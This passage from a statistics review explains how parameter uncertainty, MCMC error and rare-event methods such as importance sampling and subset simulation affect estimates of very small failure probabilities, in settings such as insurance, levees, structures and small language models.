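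Averaging can also lower an estimate. If an event is more likely than not, uncertainty about the parameters moves its probability towards one half. A quantity with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean known to be 0 exceeds −1 with probability 0.84. If the mean is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around 0, the probability falls to 0.81.

The prior can have the same effect in the far tail. If it rules out any λ above half the observed average, the predictive probability in the example is at most 10⁻¹², a million times below the plug-in estimate. This contradicts Shen and colleagues' general theorem that convexity alone makes the predictive probability larger at extreme thresholds. Their proof shows that the tail probabilities at the best-fitting value and at the posterior mean converge as the threshold rises. But the gain from averaging also shrinks to zero, so the proof does not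 establish that the predictive probability is larger.

In the 2019 version of the paper, Shen and colleagues also argue, incorrectly, that the normal tail probability is jointly convex in the mean and standard deviation. The determinant of its matrix of second derivatives is negative at every threshold, so the tail probability always curves downward along some combined change in the two parameters. Their conclusion still holds for the usual prior, because the predictive distribution is then a Student's t, which has much heavier tails than the normal.

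### How often a plug-in limit fails

Gerrard and Tsanakas approached the same problem as a regulator would. An insurer or a levee builder wants a failure probability of q and sets the limit at the level that the fitted distribution exceeds with probability q. For exponential data this level is x̄ log(1/q). If the past losses happened to be low, the limit is too low as well, and the next loss exceeds it with probability q^(x̄/λ). Averaging this over all the data sets that the insurer might have seen gives the actual failure frequency:

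[1 + (1/n) log(1/q)]⁻ⁿ

The unknown λ cancels because x̄/λ has the same distribution for every λ. Gerrard and Tsanakas proved that the unknown parameters cancel in the same way for many other families, and gave an explicit formula for normal data with unknown mean and standard deviation. The table shows the results of both formulas for 20 observations. The last column gives the number of exponential observations that would keep the actual failure frequency within twice the nominal frequency.

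| Nominal failure probability | Actual, exponential data | Actual, normal data | Observations for a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 30 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 130 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 300 |

When n is large compared with log(1/q), the actual frequency exceeds the nominal one by a factor of about exp([log(1/q)]²/(2n)). The amount of data needed to keep this factor small therefore grows with the square of log(1/q).

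The effect is modest for a Dutch coastal limit of 1 in 10,000 and a hundred years of exponential data, where the actual frequency is about 1.5 in 10,000. It is larger for an insurer that has ten observations and a European limit of 0.5%. Gerrard and Tsanakas found an actual failure frequency of 1.4% for exponential losses and 2.2% for normal ones. For Weibull losses, it was 4.4% with parameters fitted by maximum likelihood and 2.3% with a method that works better in small samples.

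Heavier tails do not by themselves make failure more likely. Exponentiating exponential losses turns them into heavy-tailed Pareto losses, but it transforms the limit in the same way, so the same data sets lead to failure. Gerrard and Tsanakas suggest that the number of unknown parameters matters more, which would explain why failure is more likely with normal data than with exponential data.

### Two remedies that agree

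Gerrard and Tsanakas propose two ways to bring the failure frequency back to q. One is to keep the plug-in calculation and aim at a stricter nominal probability q*. For exponential data the right value is

q* = exp(−n [q^(−1/n) − 1])

With 20 observations, an insurer that wants an actual failure probability of 10⁻⁶ must aim for a nominal probability of 2.3 × 10⁻⁹, which raises the limit from 13.8 to 19.9 times the average past loss.

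The other remedy is to keep q and replace the fitted distribution with the predictive one. Setting the predictive tail probability (1 + a/(n x̄))⁻ⁿ equal to q and solving for a gives n x̄ [q^(−1/n) − 1], the same limit that the stricter nominal level produces. The two agree because x̄/λ has the same distribution in the regulator's calculation, where λ is fixed and the data vary, as in the Bayesian's, where the data are fixed and λ varies over the posterior. Gerrard and Tsanakas showed that a limit from the predictive distribution fails with frequency exactly q for every family they considered, provided the prior is proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the scale parameter.

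With other priors, the actual failure frequency no longer matches the target q. For a prior proportional to λ^(−ν) and n observations, it is q^(n/(n+ν−1)). With 20 observations and a target of 10⁻⁶, a flat prior (ν = 0) gives 5 × 10⁻⁷, and ν = 3, which favours small losses, gives 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. These errors are small compared with the plug-in error, which is a factor of 27.

Gerrard and Tsanakas prefer the predictive distribution in practice because a regulator can then set one confidence level for every firm without knowing each firm's data or model. Their results assume that the family of distributions is known, that observations are independent, and that the future resembles the past. They say the calculated failure probabilities may be a best case.

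### Which summary of the posterior to use

The predictive probability is the posterior mean of the event's unknown probability. Keller, Parent and Pasanisi (2010), in *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis*, point out that the mean is the best estimate only if the loss from an error is proportional to its square. They object that engineers who use the predictive distribution adopt this loss without noticing. For a tail probability, the order of magnitude may matter more than the absolute error, and squared error in the logarithm may then be a better loss. Or the loss may need to penalize underestimates more than overestimates.

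These choices give very different estimates. In the example with 20 losses, minimising squared error in the logarithm gives the geometric mean of the posterior, which for exponential data is exactly the plug-in estimate, 10⁻⁶. The arithmetic mean is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. If underestimating is penalised 19 times as heavily as overestimating by the same amount, the best estimate is the 95th percentile, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

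For a decision that exposes someone to the event once, however, the posterior mean is the relevant figure. If the event causes a fixed loss, the expected loss is that loss multiplied by the posterior mean, regardless of the posterior's shape. The geometric mean describes a typical value of the unknown probability. It gives little weight to the roughly 14% of the posterior where the probability is above 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, even though that part contributes most of the risk.

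### The predictive reliability index

Structural engineers often express a failure probability P as a *reliability index*, β = −Φ⁻¹(P), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An index of 4 corresponds to a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. According to *Reliability*, part of a model code from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), the calculation of P should account for both statistical uncertainty and uncertainty about the model.

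If the parameters are uncertain, so is β. Suppose its posterior is normal with mean m and standard deviation s. Given β, failure has the same probability as a standard normal variable Z falling below −β, or equivalently Z + β falling below 0. Because Z + β is normal with mean m and variance 1 + s², the average failure probability is

P = Φ(−m/√(1 + s²))

The quantity m/√(1 + s²) is a *predictive reliability index*. Der Kiureghian (2008) uses this term in *Analysis of structural reliability under parameter uncertainties* for a reliability measure that includes uncertainty about the parameters. The plug-in estimate corresponds to s = 0.

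| Mean index m | s = 0 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

Ignoring an uncertainty of s = 0.5 makes the estimate too low by a factor of 5.5 at m = 4 and 41 at m = 6. *Neglect Of Parameter Estimation Uncertainty Can Significantly Overestimate Structural Reliability* reports a numerical example in which ignoring parameter uncertainty might lower the estimated failure probability by an order of magnitude.

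The table also shows that averaging over a posterior that is too narrow underestimates the tail probability. Variational posteriors are often too narrow because the usual objective penalizes missing mass only weakly. If the true s is 0.5 and the fitted s is 0.25, the estimate is too low by a factor of 3.3 at m = 4 and about 14 at m = 6. Averaging over such a fit recovers only part of the probability that the plug-in estimate misses.

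The formula assumes that β has a normal posterior. In the opening example, β is 6.0 under theory A and 1.28 under theory B, so its posterior has a mean of about 5.995 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The formula then gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, but the true average is 10⁻⁴ because the posterior puts a small probability on β = 1.28.

### Capital buffers and limits that tighten with the data

If the limit stays fixed while data accumulate, the plug-in error eventually disappears. Henkes, van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Decision-Centric Large Deviations for Data-Driven Capital Buffers in Ruin Models*, studied the case where the limit becomes stricter as data accumulate. In their model, an insurer's cumulative net loss changes by a random amount each period and falls on average. Ruin occurs if the cumulative loss ever exceeds the capital buffer. If the distribution of changes is known, the probability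 of ruin with a buffer x is at most e^(−γx), where γ is called the adjustment coefficient. A buffer of log(1/δ)/γ therefore keeps the probability of ruin to at most δ. The plug-in rule estimates γ from n past changes and uses the estimate as if it were exact.

Henkes and colleagues let the tolerated probability of ruin shrink as the amount of data n grows, setting δ = e^(−cn). They proved that, for every c > 0, the probability of ruin under the plug-in rule shrinks at a strictly slower exponential rate than δ. The insurer therefore misses its target by a factor that grows with n.

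The reason is that ruin can result from a combination of misleading data and bad luck later. Suppose the past changes make γ look too large by a small proportion ε, so that the buffer is too small. This raises the exponent of the ruin probability by an amount proportional to ε. The data needed for such an error are improbable, but this lowers the exponent only by an amount proportional to ε². For small enough ε the increase is larger than the decrease, so this combination is more probable than ruin with a correctly sized buffer. The formula for exponential data follows the same pattern. With q = e^(−cn) it becomes (1 + c)⁻ⁿ, which shrinks at the rate log(1 + c), always less than c.

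Henkes and colleagues also derived a rule that meets the target. It calculates the buffer each candidate model would require, reduces it according to how improbable the observed data would be under that model, and takes the largest result. Suppose 50 past changes have mean −1 and variance 1, and δ is 10⁻⁶. If the changes are normal, the plug-in buffer is 6.9 and the safe buffer is 12.2. For δ below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ no finite buffer is enough, because 50 observations cannot rule out, with the required confidence, models in which the insurer hardly makes a profit. In simulations with 50 observations, the plug-in rule fell short of the target rate, and the rule for normal changes came close to it.

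The guarantee concerns a probability over both the past data and the future, whereas a posterior predictive probability is conditional on the observed data. As a result, the rule can prescribe no buffer when past losses rose on average, because such data would be very improbable under any model in which the insurer is profitable. The guarantee therefore gives little reassurance to an insurer that has seen such data.

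### The Venezuelan rainfall of 1999

In December 1999 more than 410 mm of rain fell in a day in Venezuela, almost three times the previous recorded maximum, and the disaster killed an estimated 30,000 people. Shen and colleagues reproduce an analysis by Coles, Pericchi and Sisson that used 49 annual maxima to estimate how rare such a day was. The Gumbel distribution, a standard model for annual maxima, has a light upper tail. The generalised extreme value (GEV) family includes the Gumbel and adds a parameter that allows heavier tails. The table gives return periods in years, the reciprocals of the yearly probabilities.

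| Model | Method | Without the 1999 data | With the 1999 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Plug-in | 17,600,000 | 737,000 |
| Gumbel | Predictive | 2,170,000 | 233,000 |
| GEV | Plug-in | 4,280 | 302 |
| GEV | Predictive | 660 | 177 |

Without the 1999 data, averaging over the parameters instead of fixing them makes the event 8 times as probable under the Gumbel model and 6.5 times as probable under the GEV model. Switching from the Gumbel to the GEV model makes it more than 3,000 times as probable, whether the parameters are averaged or fixed. Averaging within the Gumbel model hardly helps because every Gumbel distribution has a light tail. The choice of family limits the tail shapes that averaging can include, and here it mattered far more than the choice between averaging and fixing the parameters.

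The best of these estimates, a yearly probability of 1 in 660, implies a chance of at most about 7% over 49 years, compared with about 1% for the plug-in estimate from the same family. The disaster would still have looked unlikely, but a planner could treat a 7% risk of tens of thousands of deaths very differently from a 1% risk.

### When the average rate is pessimistic

The 7% is an upper limit because the yearly probability is itself uncertain. Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, analysed this effect for safety-critical systems that must work every time they are needed. If a system fails on each demand with probability Q, it survives t demands with probability (1 − Q)^t. This is convex in Q, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least (1 − q)^t, where q is the mean of Q. An assessor who treats the mean as the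 true value will therefore either overstate the chance of at least one failure or get it exactly right.

The overstatement can be large. Strigini and Wright compare a system whose failure probability is almost certainly 10⁻⁴ with one that has a 99% chance of being perfect and a 1% chance of failing on every demand. The second has a mean failure probability 100 times as high. Yet the first has a 9.5% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 demands, while the second has a 1% chance.

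The opening example behaves similarly. The average probability of harm from one action is 10⁻⁴, and compounding it over 1,000 actions gives a 9.5% chance of at least one harm. The actual chance is about 0.1%, because harm is likely only if B is true, and B has probability 0.001. The expected number of harms is 0.1 in both calculations if the actions continue after the first harm. The actual chance of any harm is lower, but if B is true, about 100 of the 1,000 actions would do harm.

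Averaging the probability of the whole event over the posterior, instead of averaging the rate and then compounding it, avoids this error. Compounding an average can also be dangerously optimistic. Strigini and Wright note that their result does not extend in general to systems with several components. Suppose that harm requires two safeguards to fail, and that both have the same unknown failure probability: 10⁻⁹ under A and 0.1 under B. Squaring the average failure probability gives 10⁻⁸, but averaging the squares gives 0.001 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁵, a thousand times more.

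## Counting how often the event occurs in posterior draws

Averaging a rare event's probability over the posterior usually requires random draws, and the simplest way to use them is to count. For each draw of parameter values from the posterior, the user simulates one future outcome. The estimate is the share of these outcomes in which the event occurs. For example, the user can run the levee program from the first section many times and find the share of runs that return "breach".

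If the n draws are independent and come from the exact posterior, each shows the event with probability p. The share then has variance p(1 − p)/n, and dividing its standard error by p gives

relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np))

When the event's probability p is small, the relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), where n is the number of draws and np is the expected number of occurrences. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 occurrences, which means 10⁸ draws for a one-in-a-million event. At a millisecond per draw, that takes 28 hours on one processor, and a one-in-a-billion event takes more than three years.

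### When the event never occurs

By default, the software package Stan keeps 4,000 draws. If an event has probability p, all 4,000 miss it with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 7.5 × 10⁻⁴. A run with no occurrences therefore gives only a 95% upper limit of 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the true probability could be 5 × 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁹. The estimated standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), does not reflect this uncertainty because it is zero when the estimate of p is zero.

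| True probability | Chance that 4,000 draws contain no occurrence | Draws for 10% relative error | Draws without an occurrence that put the 95% limit at this probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.8% | 10⁵ | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 67% | 10⁶ | 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.6% | 10⁸ | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.9996% | 10¹¹ | 3 billion |

With too few draws, the estimate is usually too low and occasionally far too high. If p is 10⁻⁶ and a user takes 100,000 draws, about 90% of runs contain no occurrence. Most of the others contain one, which gives an estimate of 10⁻⁵. The average over many runs is correct, but no single run can give an estimate between 0 and 10⁻⁵.

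### Correlated draws

MCMC draws are correlated, so they usually carry less information than the same number of independent ones. The standard measure of the loss is the *effective sample size* (ESS), which *The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm* (2015) defines for a chosen function of the chain's state:

ESS = n / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

Here ρ_k is the correlation between the function's values k steps apart. The average of the function over the chain is about as accurate as an average over ESS independent draws. ESS varies between functions on the same chain because their correlations differ. For a rare event, the relevant function is the event's indicator, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise, and its ESS replaces n in the error formula.

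Standard software reports other ESS figures. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) proposed one for the centre of the distribution and another, the tail-ESS, for its edges. The tail-ESS is the smaller of the ESS values for two indicators, lying below the 5% quantile and lying below the 95% quantile. The top 5% of a normal distribution begins 1.6 standard deviations above the mean and the top millionth begins at 4.75, so a good tail-ESS gives little information about a one-in-a-million event. Vehtari and colleagues advise a total ESS above 400 before relying on the usual diagnostics. Even if the event's indicator had an ESS of 400, a run in which the event never occurred would only put its probability below about 0.75%.

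A user also cannot calculate the indicator's ESS from a run in which the event never occurs, because the correlations of a column of zeros are undefined. There is a theoretical answer for one simple sampler, the random-walk Metropolis algorithm, which proposes a random move from the current point and accepts it with a probability that depends on how the posterior density changes. If the algorithm rejects the move, the chain repeats its current value. Roberts, Rosenthal and colleagues (2006), in *Extremal Indices, Geometric Ergodicity of Markov Chains, and MCMC*, studied how such a chain crosses a very high threshold.

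If the tail falls faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does, a chain just above the threshold proposes a move further out about half the time and nearly always rejects it. Otherwise it proposes a move inwards, accepts it and drops below the threshold. The event therefore occurs in clusters of two draws on average, and the chain takes about twice as long as independent draws to first reach the threshold.

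This result implies two different corrections when the event is that the parameter exceeds a high level. The chance that the chain is still above the threshold halves at each step, so the correlations are about 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They add up to 1, which makes the ESS n/3. Estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within 10% then takes 3 × 10⁸ steps. After a run with no occurrence, the upper limit on the probability only doubles, to 1.5 × 10⁻³ for 4,000 steps, because it depends on the number of clusters.

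Clustering is much worse when the tail is heavy. If the tail falls like a power of the distance, a chain that crosses a high threshold tends to land far beyond it and takes many steps to return. Roberts and colleagues proved that the clusters then grow without limit as the threshold rises. Most runs of a given length will contain no occurrences of the event, and the few that contain any will have many in a row.

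No version of ESS detects a region that the chain has not reached. As *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) points out, the formula describes the chain's long-run error and does not show how many steps the chain needs before the formula applies. Vehtari and colleagues recommend running at least four chains from widely separated starting points. If chains get stuck around different peaks, their combined ESS is close to the number of peaks found.

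A sampler that finds the peak can also produce a large error. Suppose the peak corresponds to theory B in the opening example, which has posterior probability 0.001 and gives a 0.1 probability of harm. If one chain in four starts there and never leaves, the pooled draws give B a weight of 0.25. The estimated probability of harm is then 0.025, which is 250 times too high.

### Error estimates for extreme quantiles

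A levee builder has the reverse problem of finding the water level that will be exceeded with a given probability. This level is a quantile of the predictive distribution, and its natural estimate is the draw at the corresponding position in the sorted list of draws.

The standard error of an estimated quantile is the standard error of the indicator's average, divided by the density at the quantile. Sewell and Arakkal (2026), in *bayesics*, compare the number of independent draws needed to estimate a quantile and the mean with equal precision. For a normal distribution, their formula gives 7 times as many draws for the 2.5% quantile as for the mean, and about 41,000 times as many for the one-in-a-million quantile. They also simulated a regression with 25 observations using a popular package's default settings. The lower end of the 95% interval had an actual standard error of 0.0133, while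 the package reported standard errors of 0.0034 to 0.0047, which apply only to the mean.

Doss, Flegal and colleagues (2018), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles*, proved that the error in a quantile estimate from MCMC is approximately normal for long enough runs, under fairly weak conditions on the chain. They compared three ways to estimate its size:

- *Batch means* cuts the run into batches, measures how much the share of draws below the estimated quantile varies between them, and divides by an estimate of the density.
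- *Subsampling* estimates the quantile separately in many overlapping blocks and measures the spread of the results.
- *Regenerative simulation* splits the chain at random times when it in effect starts afresh, so that the pieces are independent.

They tested the methods on Student's t distributions, repeating each run 10,000 times and checking how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true quantile. For the median, runs of roughly 2,000 to 3,000 steps gave coverage of 93.5% to 95.2%. For the 95% quantile, coverage fell to 88.8%–93.2%, and runs four times as long raised it to 93.0%–97.2%. They did not test any quantile above 95%.

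The methods fail much further out in the tail. With 4,000 draws, the estimate of the level exceeded once in a million is the largest draw. Every draw in every batch lies at or below it, so batch means estimates the error as zero. Subsampling here takes the largest draw in each block of 63, and the spread of those values is unrelated to the one-in-a-million level.

Vehtari and colleagues avoid estimating the density by using a beta distribution, based on the indicator's ESS, to find a range of positions in the sorted list that probably contains the quantile. The draws at the two ends of that range form the interval. For the one-in-a-million level and 4,000 independent draws, the 90% interval runs from about the fifth-largest draw to the largest. The true level lies above every draw in 99.6% of runs, so the interval almost never contains it. Vehtari and colleagues warn that the ends of the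 interval are very noisy in extreme tails. They suggest fitting a distribution from extreme value theory to the outermost draws, which replaces the missing draws with an assumption about the shape of the tail.

Doss and colleagues also derived a guarantee for finite runs of certain well-behaved chains. In their example, 4,700 steps are enough to put the estimated median within 0.1 of the true value with probability about 0.9. For the one-in-a-million level of the same distribution, their formula requires more than 6 × 10¹² steps, however large an error the user tolerates above the true level. It requires so many because the guarantee controls the absolute error in probabilities, which has to be below 10⁻⁶ there.

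### Averaging probabilities instead of counting

Counting wastes information when the model gives the event's probability for each set of parameter values. The user can calculate that probability for each posterior draw and average the results, instead of simulating an outcome and recording 0 or 1.

In the earlier example with 20 exponential losses, the predictive probability of exceeding 13.8 times the average loss was 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. Estimating it to within 10% takes about 3.6 million independent draws by counting and about 3,800 by averaging. With independent draws, averaging is never less accurate than counting, because the variance of a probability q across draws is at most that of a 0-or-1 record with the same mean. This follows from q² being at most q when q is between 0 and 1.

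If the probability has no formula, the user can simulate many outcomes for each parameter draw. In this example, 4,000 parameter draws with 1,000 simulated losses each give a relative error of about 14%. Simulating more losses per draw can't reduce the error below 10%, the error with exact probabilities, because there are still only 4,000 parameter draws.

Averaging fails when a few rare parameter values contribute most of the total. In the same example, 1.6% of the posterior contributes half of the predictive probability, so 4,000 draws include about 64 from that part. At the higher threshold where the predictive probability is 10⁻⁹, half of it comes from about 4 draws in 100,000. About 84% of runs with 4,000 draws include none of these, and averaging needs 4.7 million draws for a 10% error, compared with 10¹¹ for counting.

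The output may show no sign of the failure. If every draw misses theory B in the opening example, each contributes 10⁻⁹, so the average is 10⁻⁹ with an apparent standard error of zero. Counting would have given an estimate of zero, which would at least have looked suspicious.

The zero-count limit also applies to parameter values. After 4,000 independent draws, values that make the event more probable than any of the drawn values did may still have a posterior probability of up to 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the event could be certain under them. Averaging therefore cannot establish a smaller upper limit than counting unless the user knows something about the values that the draws missed. For example, if the event's probability cannot exceed 0.1 under any parameter values, the missed values add at most 7.5 × 10⁻⁵.

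A study of a capsule for bringing samples back from space shows how uneven the contributions can be. *A Case Study on Quantifying Reliability under Extreme Risk Constraints* (Sanderson, Braverman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the probability that the sample container's peak acceleration on landing would exceed 3,000 times gravity. The target was at most one in a million. Engineers had measured 15 material properties 3 to 12 times each and had run a computationally intensive impact simulation 25 times.

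Sanderson and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to the 25 results, a statistical model that interpolates between runs and attaches a normally distributed error to each prediction. They then took 2,000 draws from the posterior of all the uncertain parameters. For each draw, they simulated 1,000 sets of material properties and averaged the probability of exceeding the threshold across them. Over the 2,000 draws, the median probability was 0.13 per million and the mean was 1.16 per million. The mean is the posterior predictive probability, so the design narrowly missed its target, although the median was well below it. The lower half of the draws contributed at most 6% of the mean.

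More draws would not have resolved the uncertainty. None of the 25 simulations exceeded 2,749 times gravity, so the estimate depends on assuming that the fitted model's error remains normal far beyond its data. The estimate also depends on the prior. When Sanderson and colleagues fixed the parameters that control how quickly the predictions change with the inputs, instead of averaging over them, the mean and the median were both above one in a million. They traced the lower result from averaging to the prior they had chosen for those parameters.

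Picard and Williams (2013) found in *Rare Event Estimation for Computer Models* (The American Statistician) that drawing from the posterior is inefficient when a rare event depends strongly on some of the parameters, and that the corresponding normalised estimates can be seriously biased even with a million draws. People use normalised estimates, which weight each draw and divide by the sum of the weights, when they know the posterior density only up to a constant.

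Dividing by the total weight can itself cause a bias. Suppose a region has posterior probability 0.01, but the sampler lands there only once in 100 million draws on average. A run of a million draws then has a 1% chance of reaching it. If one draw does land there, it gets a million times the weight of an ordinary draw, so it makes up half of the total weight. The estimated probability of the region is zero in 99% of runs and 0.5 in the rest, which averages 0.005, half the true value. Picard and Williams got far better results from methods that push draws toward the event.

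### Bias from a fixed step size

Some samplers converge to the wrong distribution. The *Langevin algorithm* moves each draw a short way up the slope of the log posterior density and then adds normal noise. For a posterior that is N(0, 1), a step of size h takes x to

x′ = x − hx + √(2h) Z

where Z is a fresh standard normal variable. If x has variance v, then x′ has variance (1 − h)²v + 2h. In the long run the two are equal, which gives

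v = 1/(1 − h/2)

With h = 0.1 the variance is 1.053 instead of 1. The distribution is still exactly normal with mean 0, so checking the mean and the central range will show almost nothing wrong. But the probability of exceeding 5 is 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, too high by a factor of 1.9. The factor is 1.3 at a threshold of 3 and 2.5 at 6, consistent with the earlier rule that the effect of a variance error grows with the square of the distance.

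A longer run only brings the estimate closer to the biased value of 5.5 × 10⁻⁷. Comparing several chains doesn't help either, because they all have the same bias and so agree with one another. Reducing h to 0.01 cuts the overestimate at 5 to about 7%, but the chain then moves more slowly. The ESS for the mean falls from n/19 to n/199, so estimating the mean with the same precision takes about ten times as many steps.

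The usual remedy is to accept or reject each move with the Metropolis rule, which makes the long-run distribution exactly the posterior. Each decision requires the posterior density at the proposed point, which takes a lot of computation when the data set is large, so some users skip the correction. Vehtari and colleagues note that a corrected chain can get stuck where the density curves sharply, because its steps are too large for the rule to accept. If the rare event happens mostly in such a region, a finite run may still give it far too little or far too much weight.

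## Sampling toward the rare event

Direct counting needs about 10⁸ draws to estimate a one-in-a-million probability to within 10%, because almost every draw misses the event. Two standard methods make the event appear more often. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, under which the event is common, and corrects for the change. Splitting reaches the event through a series of intermediate events, each fairly common once the previous one has happened.

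### Importance sampling

In the opening example, theory B has a posterior probability of only 0.001 but accounts for nearly all the risk. Suppose a user draws A and B with probability one half each, instead of in proportion to the posterior. To correct for this, the user multiplies each draw's probability of harm by the theory's posterior probability divided by one half. This weight is 1.998 for A and 0.002 for B. Each draw of A then contributes 2 × 10⁻⁹ and each draw of B contributes 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the long-run average is the correct value, 10⁻⁴. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes 100 of these draws, or about 100,000 draws from the posterior.

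In general, for an event E, a true distribution P and a sampling distribution Q,

P(E) = average over Q of (P/Q) × 1_E

where P/Q is the ratio of the densities and 1_E is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. The formula is exact as long as Q can reach every part of the event that P can reach.

For a standard normal quantity, the level exceeded once in a million is 4.75. If the user draws from a normal distribution centred on 4.75 instead of 0, about half the draws exceed the level, and each of those gets a weight of at most about 10⁻⁵. About 540 draws estimate the one-in-a-million probability with a relative error of 10%.

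The best Q is the true distribution restricted to the event. Every weight then equals P(E), so a single draw gives the exact answer. But calculating the weight requires knowing P(E), so practical methods look for a Q that is close to this ideal and easy to sample.

The main danger is that the event can occur in a second way that the draws almost never reach. Suppose the event is that the normal quantity lies more than 4.75 from zero in either direction, which has probability 2 × 10⁻⁶. Only about one in 10²¹ draws centred on 4.75 reaches the lower tail, so in practice the estimate settles at 10⁻⁶, half the true value, and its apparent standard error keeps shrinking as the user adds draws.

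A common precaution is to take a fixed share of the draws from the original distribution. With a share of one tenth, no weight can exceed 10, so a rare draw from a neglected region cannot dominate the estimate. But the user still needs about ten million draws to hit the neglected lower tail once.

### Splitting

Splitting writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. For the normal quantity above, the levels 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75 have tail probabilities of 10⁻¹, 10⁻² and so on down to 10⁻⁶. A draw above one level has a 0.1 probability of being above the next, so the probability of exceeding 4.75 is 0.1⁶. Engineers call the method *subset simulation*. It usually finds the levels as it runs:

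1. Take 1,000 draws from the original distribution and set the first level so that the highest 100 lie above it.
2. Start a Markov chain from each of those 100 draws and run it for ten steps, rejecting any move that falls below the level. This gives 1,000 draws from the distribution above the level.
3. Set the next level at the top tenth of the new draws, and repeat until the level reaches the threshold of the event.
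4. Multiply the shares that survived at each stage.

If the draws at each level were independent, a share of 0.1 estimated from N draws would have a relative variance of 9/N. Over six levels the variances would add up to 54/N, so a 10% relative error would require 5,400 draws per level, or 32,400 in total. The total number of draws grows with the square of the number of levels, whereas the number needed for direct counting grows in proportion to 1/p.

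| Probability | Draws for 10% error, counting | Splitting, independent draws | Importance sampling centred on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁶ | 14,400 | 420 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 32,400 | 540 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ | 72,900 | 690 |

Importance sampling appears to need far less computation here because the example specifies exactly where to sample. Splitting needs only a score that measures how close each draw is to the event.

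The draws within a level are correlated in practice, because each chain starts from a survivor of the previous level. If the chains rejected every move, the 1,000 draws would contain 100 distinct values after one selection, 10 after two and one after three, and the level could not rise any further.

Splitting can also miss a route to the rare event. Suppose the event is again a value above 6 in the earlier posterior with the distant lump. The lump holds only 0.0001 of the mass, so in 90% of runs none of the first 1,000 draws comes from it. The levels then follow the tail of the main peak. The true value is 10⁻⁴, but the estimate ends up between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, depending on how far the chains can jump. In most of the other runs a single draw comes from the lump, and the estimate is about 10⁻³.

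Importance sampling gives an estimate of exactly zero when no draw produces the event, and splitting with levels fixed in advance does so when no draw reaches the next level.

### Turning the data into an event

Many rare-event methods need an explicit distribution for the unknowns, but after a Bayesian update the user often has only draws from the posterior. Straub, Papaioannou and Betz (2016) say in *Bayesian analysis of rare events* that fitting a distribution to those draws can cause significant errors. They instead treat the data as another event, so that the whole calculation uses only the prior.

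It builds on a simple way to sample from a posterior. Draw the unknowns x from the prior and a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, and keep x only if

u ≤ c L(x)

where L is the likelihood and the constant c is small enough that c L(x) never exceeds 1. The draws that survive follow the posterior exactly. If Z is the event that a draw survives and F is the failure, then

P(F | data) = P(F and Z) / P(Z)

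Z becomes rare when there are many data, because few draws from the prior fit them well. This makes the simple procedure too slow, but splitting can still reach Z. One run of splitting moves from the prior to Z, and a second starts from the draws in Z and moves to F.

Straub and colleagues tested subset simulation on a structure that fails if the load exceeds its capacity. Before any measurement, the failure probability was 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. A measurement then put the capacity at 8, below the prior mean of 12, which raised the failure probability to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Subset simulation with 1,000 draws per level gave estimates between 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.1 × 10⁻⁴, using 6,300 runs of the model. Direct counting with ten million runs gave estimates between 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. Subset simulation got the order of magnitude right with less than a thousandth of the computation. For the failure probability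 before the measurement, the spread of its estimates was nearly twice what independent draws would give.

It did much worse on a problem about fluid diffusing through a material of uncertain properties, with ten unknowns and eleven sensor readings. Estimates of the failure probability ranged from 7 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻³, a factor of more than 8,000. A method that samples around the most likely failure point gave about 10⁻³. Straub and colleagues explain that many measurements make the region Z narrow, so the chains stay close to their starting points. They warn that the approach is ineffective with very vague priors and may fail entirely when the likelihood is much more sharply peaked than the prior.

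### Tests where the true value is known

These methods are hard to test on real posteriors because nobody knows the true tail probability. Small language models run fast enough for researchers to count rare events directly, so the methods can be tested on them. In these tests, the model's parameters are known and the uncertainty is in its input, so there is no posterior.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated the probability that a small transformer would output a particular token (a word or piece of a word) when given a random input, such as a string of hexadecimal characters or unrelated English words. They used three models, with one, two and four layers. Each model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, and Wu and Hilton always took the highest-scoring one as the output. They ran each model on 2³² inputs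 (4.3 billion) from each of eight input distributions, and selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only about 2¹⁶ runs (65,536), too few to estimate these probabilities by counting how often the token appeared.

They compared four methods:

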